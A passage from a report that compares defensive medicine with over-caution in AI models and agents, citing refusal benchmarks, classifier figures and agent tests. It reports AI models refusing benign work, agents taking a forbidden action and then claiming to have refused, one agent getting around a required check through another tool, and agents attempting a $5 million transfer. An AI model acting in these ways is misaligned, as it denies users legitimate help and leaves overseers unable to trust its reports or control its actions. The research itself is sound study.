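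Some studies did find that patients were worse off after liability fell. In Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, one study found that caps increased deaths from medical and surgical complications, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents but no increase in deaths. But two studies found fewer accidental deaths, possibly because more doctors were available to treat the injured. The threat of a lawsuit might make hospitals more careful about infections and surgical errors even if it also leads doctors to order useless scans. If so, removing the threat would reduce spending on scans but harm some patients.

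Births show that the type of reform matters. In a 2008 study of American birth records, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that caps on noneconomic damages led to more caesareans and more complications. If obstetricians perform caesareans to avoid lawsuits, as they often say, caps should have led to fewer of them.

Another reform, which limited "joint and several liability", had the opposite effect on complications. Under that rule, a patient can collect the whole award from any one defendant, such as a wealthy hospital, even if the doctor was mostly at fault. Limiting it ties each defendant's payment more closely to their own share of the blame. Currie and MacLeod found that this reduced complications and induced labour. Their results suggest that some obstetricians were operating too often for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, and that fear of being blamed for a bad operation had been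 restraining them.

Later studies of births have had mixed results. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that malpractice reforms reduced intensive procedures such as caesareans, ten that the reforms increased them, and 30 with no clear effect. Two studies found that caps on damages reduced caesareans among women without high-risk pregnancies, who are most likely to have an unnecessary one.

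Defensive medicine may at least protect the doctor. In 2015, Anupam Jena and colleagues found that Florida hospital doctors who spent more on their patients faced fewer malpractice claims the following year. Among internists, the yearly risk of a claim was 1.5% for the lowest spenders and 0.3% for the highest (figures also reported in Katz), a difference of one claim a year for every 83 doctors.

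Jena and colleagues could not tell why higher-spending doctors had fewer claims. Their patients may have been easier to treat, or the additional tests may have caught problems early. Patients with bad outcomes may also have been less inclined to sue a doctor who had visibly made an extra effort, in which case the spending mostly benefited the doctor. Whatever the cause, a doctor who sees this pattern has a reason to keep spending.

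### Harm from unnecessary tests

An unnecessary test can injure a patient directly. An abdominal CT scan, which uses X-rays, delivers a dose of roughly one rem. At the NRC's estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ cancer deaths per person-rem, a million unnecessary abdominal scans would cause about 580 cancer deaths. The estimate relies on the linear no-threshold model, so the true number could be smaller. Medicine and nuclear power have separate systems of caution, with the odd result that a hospital may order a scan to avoid a lawsuit and give the patient ten times the dose that a nuclear plant may give a member of the public in a year.

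False alarms probably affect more people. Suppose doctors test 10,000 patients for a disease that ten of them have, and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. About 500 patients will receive a false alarm. Most will face only another test and a few anxious days, but some will have a biopsy or an operation with its own risks. Testing a group with fewer sick people produces about as many false alarms but fewer useful diagnoses, so tests ordered mainly for legal reasons are likely to have the worst ratio of harm to benefit.

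Researchers have seldom measured this harm in defensive care because medical records do not include a doctor's reason for ordering a test. Carroll and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying scans whose value other researchers had already assessed. For example, a lower-back scan does little for a patient with uncomplicated back pain, but a chest scan is valuable for a patient with a history of cancer. The increase in care after a malpractice claim included low-value scans as well as valuable ones.

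### Remedies and their results

Damage caps have been studied the most. In a review of the research, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that, on balance, caps reduce malpractice risk, the use of many services and overall spending, without making patients worse off. They find no clear effect on diagnostic tests, the usual example of defensive medicine. Their conclusion about overall spending is stronger than the individual studies support. Two of the main Medicare studies found that caps raised spending on doctors' services and had no discernible effect on hospital spending. The review was funded in part by the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in fewer lawsuits.

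Caps seem to do more to prevent avoidance. Several studies found that they increased the number of doctors in a state, and one found the increase only in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Another found no effect overall but an increase in rural areas, where patients have the fewest alternatives. Some of those doctors presumably came from other states, so the national gain is smaller than the state gains combined. Caps also reduce compensation for the patients with the most serious injuries, a loss that studies of medical spending leave out.

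Guideline-based protection gives doctors a defence, or "safe harbour", if they followed an accepted guideline, so a doctor could skip a scan that the guideline does not recommend. Maine tried this in the 1990s in four specialties, including emergency medicine and obstetrics, but doctors hardly ever used the defence in court and the state found no measurable effect on claims. The Florida doctors changed their behaviour even after claims that ended in their favour, which suggests that a guideline that only helps doctors win would not remove much of their fear. It would have to be clear enough to stop patients' lawyers from filing the claim.

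There is better evidence that doctors respond when the law changes the standard of care. American courts once judged doctors by local custom, but many states later adopted a national standard. Frakes (2015), in the University of Chicago Law Review, cites his earlier finding that this change closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various procedures and the national average. Use rose in states that had been below the average and fell in states that had been above it, with no detectable change in patients' health. A new standard of care gives doctors a reason to change a particular practice, whereas a cap on damages leaves them unsure what a court will expect.

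The direction of that change depends on the standard. If the national norm already includes unnecessary scans, holding everyone to it will spread them. A standard based on evidence about which tests help patients could reduce unnecessary scans, but someone would have to keep it up to date and courts would have to accept it.

Pressure for malpractice reform is growing again. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that malpractice premiums have risen in recent years and that the American Medical Association was campaigning for further reform in late 2025. Mello and her colleagues thought that other changes, such as no longer paying doctors for each separate service, would probably save more money. Frakes found that defensive medicine depends partly on how much doctors earn from extra care. But payment reform would not eliminate defensive medicine, since military doctors, many of them on salary, still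 ordered more tests for patients who could sue.

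## How often are AI models and agents too cautious?

Excessive caution is easier to measure in AI models than in doctors, since anyone can give a model thousands of harmless requests and count how many it refuses. In general tests from 2026, some leading models refuse fewer than 1% of harmless requests, but refusals remain much more common in biology and computer security. AI agents are sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough, and a model that refuses too much in conversation can still act too readily when it has tools.

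### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it to refuse requests. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

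Each example also changes how the model responds to similar prompts. If a model trains on prompt x with answer y, the probability that it gives the same answer to another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K is high for two prompts when a training step that changes the model's answer to one also changes its answer to the other. "How to kill a python process" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but it looks a lot like a harmful question about killing something. When a model learns to refuse the harmful question, it becomes more likely to refuse the harmless one.

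Lu and colleagues observed this in three small models, which they trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. As training progressed, the two larger models came to reject more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their rejections of harmless look-alikes rose at the same time, to more than 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form, reached about 10% before training finished. The mechanism may carry over to leading models, but the percentages probably don't, because those models are far larger and their developers work hard on this problem.

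Some refusals come from classifiers, smaller AI systems that companies run alongside a model to check requests and answers, and which can block them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counted classifier blocks separately from the model's own refusals for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Over 7,664 test prompts, a classifier blocked the request 794 times and the model refused 790 times. Of the classifier's blocks, 517 were on prompts that the test's sources had labelled benign.

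### Refusing, hedging, asking and giving up

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete 200 old backup files. The agent might refuse because deleting files is dangerous. It might explain how to delete files in general but leave the work to the user. It might ask for confirmation before deleting each file, or it might delete 40 files and stop without telling the user.

After a refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. A vague answer can do more damage if the user takes it for a complete one. A question takes a few seconds to answer if the user is at their desk, but an agent that is supposed to work until morning can lose the night waiting for a reply. Silently abandoning the task may be worst, because the user may believe the agent has finished.

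Any of these responses could also be right. The agent should ask once before deleting the files if they might be the only copies. Hedging less does not always improve a model's answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, says that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

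### Refusal rates in conversation

The first widely used tests of over-refusal consisted of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, with 250 such prompts written by hand and checked by experts. Cui and colleagues followed with OR-Bench in 2024. A model's score is the share of prompts it refuses. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score of zero, so researchers usually test models on harmful prompts as well.

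Older tests no longer distinguish recent models well because the models refuse so few of the prompts, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The hardest part of OR-Bench is an exception. Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of those prompts, but the model itself refused only 6.2%, and a classifier blocked the other 17.4%.

Anthropic tests its models with its own set of benign prompts on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. In September 2026 it reported that Fable 5.1 refused none of them when programmers used the model directly, and 0.34% on the company's consumer website, where the model receives extra safety instructions. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, refused 0.59% and 1.54% respectively. Anthropic ran these tests without its classifiers, so refusal rates for users would have been higher.

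The company also tests Claude Code, its coding agent, with 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones about computer security.

| Model | Malicious requests not refused | Permitted requests not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |

Opus 5 helped with nearly every permitted request but also with more malicious ones than any other model, as one would expect if models differed only in caution. But Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and completed more of the permitted ones, so a better model can reduce one error without increasing the other. Small differences in the table mean little because Anthropic ran each prompt ten times. Mythos 5.1's 1.6% shortfall is about ten failures in 610 attempts, so they could all come from one prompt.

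A newer model can over-refuse more than the one before it. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

Refusal rates are far higher in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts about biological research 91.7% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. These rates are rough because the test used only 12 benign prompts, with five attempts at each. Refusal rates also varied with the developer and the framing. Across the whole test, which included prompts that were not benign, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 each refused less than 1% of the time. One alternative framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%.

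### Four rates for one model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows how much a refusal rate depends on what is counted. When a classifier detected a request in a sensitive field, it sent the request to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Programmers who used the model directly got no answer to these requests by default. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, and another independent tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

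| What the figure counts | Rate for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused in Anthropic's test, without classifiers | 0.01% |
| Sessions affected by a classifier | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's tasks sent to a weaker model | About 8% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |

All four figures can be accurate. Most people never ask about biology, so a filter that blocks almost every biology question affects few sessions.

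Anthropic had blocked so much on purpose. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and that Anthropic could not yet separate dangerous questions from innocent ones precisely enough. The company expected many false alarms, but the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. By the reasoning behind the risk threshold, a potential catastrophe can justify refusing even when harm is very unlikely.

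That argument is stronger for questions about viruses than for a patient's question about a blood test, which the filter also caught. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about benign uses and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions. If so, most of the earlier fallbacks happened because the classifier was imprecise, and they added little safety beyond what a better classifier could provide. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it still chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity, and that model's classifiers blocked more defensive coding than those of Opus 5.

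### Security defenders turned away

People who protect computer systems have to discuss attacks, so their requests often resemble an attacker's. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may refuse fewer legitimate requests.

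Most refusals involved urgent work. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests about reading activity logs. These figures include both outright refusals and vague answers that avoided practical detail.

Telling models that the work was authorised made them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a claim, such as that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Attackers often make the same claim, so models may have learned to treat it as a trick. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same.

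Campbell and colleagues also emphasise that models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the rate for other requests. But the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so only about 5% of requests can have contained such words, and those account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. By the same arithmetic, the study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, is based on about ten requests.

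The overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better. When the researchers trained a program on numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning, it rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an accepted one 83% of the time. A program given only whether the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the explanation that refusals spread to similar prompts, and suggests that the models were not simply reacting to forbidden words.

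A student can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but an autonomous agent may not be able to. Campbell and colleagues warn that the agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that the task is complete.

A model that rarely refuses can still refuse questions that matter. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military questions, the model that refused most often declined only nine questions, or 1.7%. But refusals tended to involve grave decisions, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees. With so few refusals, this pattern is only suggestive.

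### When agents should act and when they should stop

A test that counted only refusals as errors would favour an agent that did whatever it was told. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that also penalises agents for acting when they shouldn't. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, one task is clear and possible, and the agent should do it. The other differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

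For example, a user might ask for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the altered task, the file is dated 2024, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. Other changes remove a necessary detail, break a tool or reveal a danger partway through the task. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks in a pair right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

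The researchers tested 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The table shows the average and three of the models.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

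Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had almost the same overall score, but Gemini was better at acting and Opus at holding back. Opus was the only model that held back correctly more often than it acted correctly.

On average, the agents failed 19.4% of the tasks they should have done. This is an upper limit on how often they were too cautious, because it includes tasks they tried to do but got wrong. When they should have held back, they went ahead in 19.7% of runs. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. In 17.8%, they avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user anything was wrong.

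Half of the tasks in the benchmark are ones an agent should not do. If such tasks are rarer in ordinary use, those rates may overstate the problem of boldness compared with caution. Suppose that only five tasks in 100 are like that. At the benchmark's rates, an agent would wrongly do about one of those five and fail up to 18 of the 95 it should do. Which problem is worse depends on how many of those 18 failures come from caution and how much harm the one wrong action does.

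The agents paid little attention to how much harm an action could do. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Several cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account had too little money. A decision-maker who followed the risk threshold would need much more certainty before sending $5 million than before writing a summary.

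AI systems generated the tasks and judged the agents' answers, so some of the scores may be wrong. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them well designed.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Most safety training teaches a model what to write, and that caution may not extend to what it does. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matched versions of the same harmful requests, first in ordinary chat and then with tools that could, for example, place a trade or change a student's grade. Fixed rules identified 20 kinds of forbidden action.

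In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. But when they had tools, they took a forbidden action on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B had the biggest gap even though it refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, so its chat refusals were a misleading measure of its safety.

None of the five is a leading model, but stronger models show a smaller effect in the same direction. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Every model refused fewer harmful requests when it had tools. The share not refused rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, the most careful model without tools.

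A model can look safe because it rarely uses its tools. Command R 7B made the fewest forbidden calls in the study by Gupta and colleagues, but more because of inactivity than good judgement. It used a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and broke a rule every time it did. It also used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some harmless requests may not have needed a tool, so over-caution may not explain the whole difference.

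The researchers also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted forbidden actions. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented only some of those actions, and it did so mostly by making the models stop using tools at all. Strengthening it enough to prevent nearly all of them either suppressed harmless tool use too or made the output worse.

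Opus 4.7 seems to be too cautious on some tasks and not cautious enough on others. It refused nearly all the benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench*. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, however, it failed to hold back properly on about a fifth of the tasks where it should have, and in one case it got around a required check by using a different tool. The two tests cover different subjects, so they do not isolate the effect of tools, but they show that neither "cautious" nor "bold" describes the model accurately across all its work.

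### Approval without reading

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The software around the model usually decides when to ask, but the effect on the user is the same as if the model had asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for whole tasks. The high approval rate could mean that most commands were safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

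The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But the share of dangerous commands they stopped also fell as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was using the results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

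Other users turn off permission requests entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a short command to run a script also approves everything in the script.

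*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than growing trust. But users who switch off confirmations do not always give up control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have decided that watching the work was a better use of their attention than approving every step.

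Asking for approval too often can lead an agent to take harmful actions. If it asks about 50 harmless commands, the user is less likely to read the request about the dangerous one before approving it.

### What users lose

There is little direct evidence of how much time people lose when agents ask for confirmation. Anthropic says that business customers who use its automated check submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. But customers who chose to use the check may already have been more productive, and more code changes do not necessarily mean more useful work. Adding up the time people spend answering requests understates the loss. A hundred requests that take ten seconds each add up to only about 17 minutes, but an agent that stops to ask just after its user has gone home may do nothing until morning.

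Failed tasks are easier to count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published two sets of scores from its tests of Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The first is closer to what users of the website experienced, and the second to what programmers would get without arranging a fallback.

The available figures for medical questions cover how often models refuse or fall back, not how this affects people's health. Anthropic says Fable 5's users should now see far fewer fallbacks on subjects including lab results and symptoms. It does not report whether the weaker fallback model gave worse answers or whether anyone put off seeing a doctor. Many users who were switched to that model probably lost little, since it was still capable and answered their questions.

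Safety advice can be harder to replace, and some tests penalize models for giving it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused to tell a user what dose of a drug to inject but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many such answers as failures because they contained practical detail, even though many also discouraged drug use. Training a model to do better on such a test might teach it to withhold advice that prevents infections and overdoses.

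To measure the harm, researchers would have to find out what people did after a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 0.34% of ten million health questions, or 34,000. If one refusal in 1,000 leads someone to delay treatment they need, 34 people are affected. If one in 50 does, 680 are. The number of refusals is the same in both cases, so researchers would need to follow users who were refused and similar users who got an answer, and compare what happened to them.

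## Do the causes found in the professions also act on AI agents?

An AI model has no licence or career to protect, so it cannot practise defensive medicine in the way a doctor can. Its developer has more to fear, because customers and governments can sue it and journalists can embarrass it, and the developer decides how the model is trained and what its filters block. But a developer also loses customers when its model is unhelpful, a pressure that drug and nuclear regulators do not face.

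### Who gets blamed

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in separate state courts. Their main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that "rogue" agents commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Florida had already sued in June, and California followed in November. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that California accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

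The states still have to prove these allegations, but the list shows what a developer can expect to be blamed for. None of the alleged harms comes from a refusal to help. A user can cancel a subscription if a chatbot won't answer a question about a symptom, but would struggle to prove in court what the answer would have been worth. Settlements can be large. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its social media platforms.

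Even so, lawsuits do not always make refusal the safest choice. A model that refuses to talk to a suicidal user might also be accused of failing to discourage suicide. The states also object to ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which they say OpenAI used to keep people engaged. If they are right, OpenAI's wish to please its customers made the model too compliant.

A company can also reduce its legal risk without making better decisions about when to help. Florida's claims against OpenAI include failure to warn users about risks such as self-harm, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The easiest response to such a claim is to add warnings to more answers, whether or not anyone reads them. This would resemble excessive record-keeping, clinicians' most common example of defensive practice.

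### Did the pressure change the models?

The October suits are too recent to show an effect, and OpenAI had introduced some of its protections before the states sued. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls, appeared in August.

In 2025, after accusations that ChatGPT had caused people to harm themselves, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. In the same post, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he acknowledged that this had made it less useful to many users who had no mental health problems.

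OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of the model on deliberately difficult conversations. The model changed most on the subjects for which the company was facing blame. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance on the chatbot, but by only 1 to 8 percentage points for hate, harassment and illicit behaviour.

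But this does not prove that blame was the cause. The mental health score had much more room to improve, and a company that cared only about its users would also have started with its worst results. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the changes. Much of the tightening probably corrected errors of action, since the earlier model had failed most of the mental health tests. Any excessive caution would have affected the other users Altman mentioned, whom these scores do not cover.

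Pressure from officials is harder to assess. In July 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether those changes protected the public or only satisfied the officials.

The best study of defensive medicine compared patients who could sue with patients in the same hospitals who could not. Nobody has an equivalent comparison for chatbots, because a company usually offers the same model to everyone in the country.

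### How graders pass the imbalance on

Developers train models partly by having human raters or automated graders score their answers. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If graders penalise harm but not failures to help, a model can become too cautious without any fear of blame.

Suppose a grader gives 0 to a harmful answer and 1 to anything harmless, including a refusal. If an answer has a probability p of being harmful, answering earns 1 − p on average and refusing earns 1. Refusing scores higher at any risk above zero. Now suppose the grader adds a bonus w when a harmless answer also helps the user. Answering then earns (1 − p)(1 + w), which is more than 1 when

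p < w/(1 + w).

With a bonus of one ninth of a point, the model should answer whenever the risk is below 10%. That is the right threshold if the harm is nine times the benefit, as in the example at the start of the report. With a bonus of 0.01 of a point, the threshold falls to about 1%.

Published safety scores often give no credit for helpful answers. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) is the share of responses that do not break the company's content rules, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The card gives no rate of wrongful refusals, although it includes a separate test of how well the model handles health conversations. Companies may train on different scores from those they publish, so the published scores are only indirect evidence of what their models learn.

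Safety training can make an agent much less useful, and a safety test can miss the loss. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 18,749 examples that combined refusals of harmful requests with ordinary uses of tools. For harmful requests made at the start of a session, the share it handled safely rose from 44.1% to 91.4%. But its accuracy on a test of long tasks with tools fell from 64% to 17%, and the researchers report that it largely stopped using its tools. The team that created the training examples had found little loss of usefulness, but it had checked only with the harmless tasks from a safety test. Sun and colleagues used harder tasks and checked whether the agent had completed them correctly.

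Graders can make a model too cautious or too bold, depending on which outcomes they can see. A user who rates a conversation knows at once whether the answer was pleasant and useful, but may not discover for months that it fed a delusion. If a developer trains on such ratings, the model will learn to please people even when that harms them, which is what the states allege about sycophancy.

Developers can measure both whether a safety change works and whether it affects ordinary conversations. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT short summaries of safety-related context, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

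### Do restrictions accumulate?

Only a few weeks after OpenAI limited ChatGPT, Altman said new safeguards would let the company "safely relax" the limits in most cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT respond more like a real person*. He called ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" in the same post. If AI rules worked like Devanney's ratchet, developers would instead add restrictions after each incident and rarely remove them.

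OpenAI loosened its model in March 2026, after users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant was too cautious and preachy. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes a user who wanted help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. The old model declined to help anyone hit a real target and offered to work with made-up numbers. The new model asked about the bow, the arrow and the wind, and started on the calculation.

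The system card shows what happened to safety scores over three versions of the model.

| Type of content | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |

The lower scores for self-harm and sexual content suggest that reducing refusals made the model less safe on those topics, though OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI considered the drop for violent illicit behaviour statistically weak. The score for non-violent illicit behaviour rose while the company was reducing refusals, so a developer can sometimes reduce both unnecessary refusals and harmful responses.

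Anthropic's retraining of its biology filter in August 2026, described in the previous section, is another documented case of a company loosening a restriction. But some restrictions have stayed in place. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and delayed it twice. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

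These cases show that companies sometimes loosen restrictions they have imposed on themselves, but not that anyone regularly reviews old filters and removes those that no longer help. Companies are likely to start with the restrictions that annoy many paying customers, while a filter that blocks a few researchers could last for years.

Legal commitments may also be harder to undo than a company's own policies. If OpenAI settled the state suits by promising particular safeguards, it could not drop them just because a better model had made them unnecessary. Officials can avoid this problem by saying when a restriction should end. For example, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, 15 states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to a hacking incident until it showed that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

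### Refusals within a conversation

Caution can also build up within a single session, because a model's earlier exchanges influence its later answers. Sun and colleagues tested this by filling an agent's conversation history with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal the researchers had written. They then gave the agent ordinary tasks and counted how many it refused.

| Model | Ordinary tasks refused with no earlier refusals | After 20 earlier refusals |
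|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The effect was large in both Llama models and barely present in Qwen3-30B, so it is not inevitable in language models. Few real sessions would include 20 harmful requests in a row. The models also had not written the refusals themselves, and a model might react differently to its own words. Unlike a nuclear regulation, this kind of caution disappears when the user starts a new conversation without the old history.

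The study's main finding is about too little caution. The researchers asked seven models to carry out 400 harmful tasks, such as committing fraud or invading someone's privacy, after different numbers of ordinary tasks. Every model was least safe at the start of a session. Llama-3.3-70B avoided harmful actions in only 23.6% of cases when the harmful request came first, but in 61.9% after 20 ordinary tasks. The safest model, Gemma4-26B, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%.

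The models became safer after completing these ordinary tasks, which contained nothing about safety, and their average scores on two tests of tool use barely changed. The planted refusals, however, lowered average scores on both tests. In contrast to the models, human reviewers in the Anthropic experiment described earlier stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The researchers tested seven models with publicly available weights, but not the leading commercial agents.

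### Where an AI agent differs from a professional

Unlike a patient who thinks the FDA is too slow, a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can switch to a competitor. Many users also notice immediately when a model refuses them, which makes excessive caution much easier to see than it is in drug approval. But competition works poorly for harms and losses that customers don't notice. A user may never learn that a vague answer left out the useful part, and the victims of a cyberattack are usually not customers of the developer whose model the attacker used. A developer that gains from every helpful answer but bears only part of the harm is in the same position as the salesperson described earlier, whose private threshold was too high.

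Scale also matters, because a flaw in a popular model can affect millions of people in the same week. One doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, and a second doctor may correct it. Repeating a decision many times greatly increases the value of finding out the risk before acting. In the earlier example, where the risk was equally likely to be 1% or 17%, learning the true figure was worth 0.35 per case. Over a million cases that comes to 350,000, and a developer needs to learn the figure only once. Repetition alone does not change the risk threshold, because the benefits are repeated too. But the threshold should fall if many failures at once would do more damage than the same failures spread over years, for example by shutting down several hospitals' computers together.

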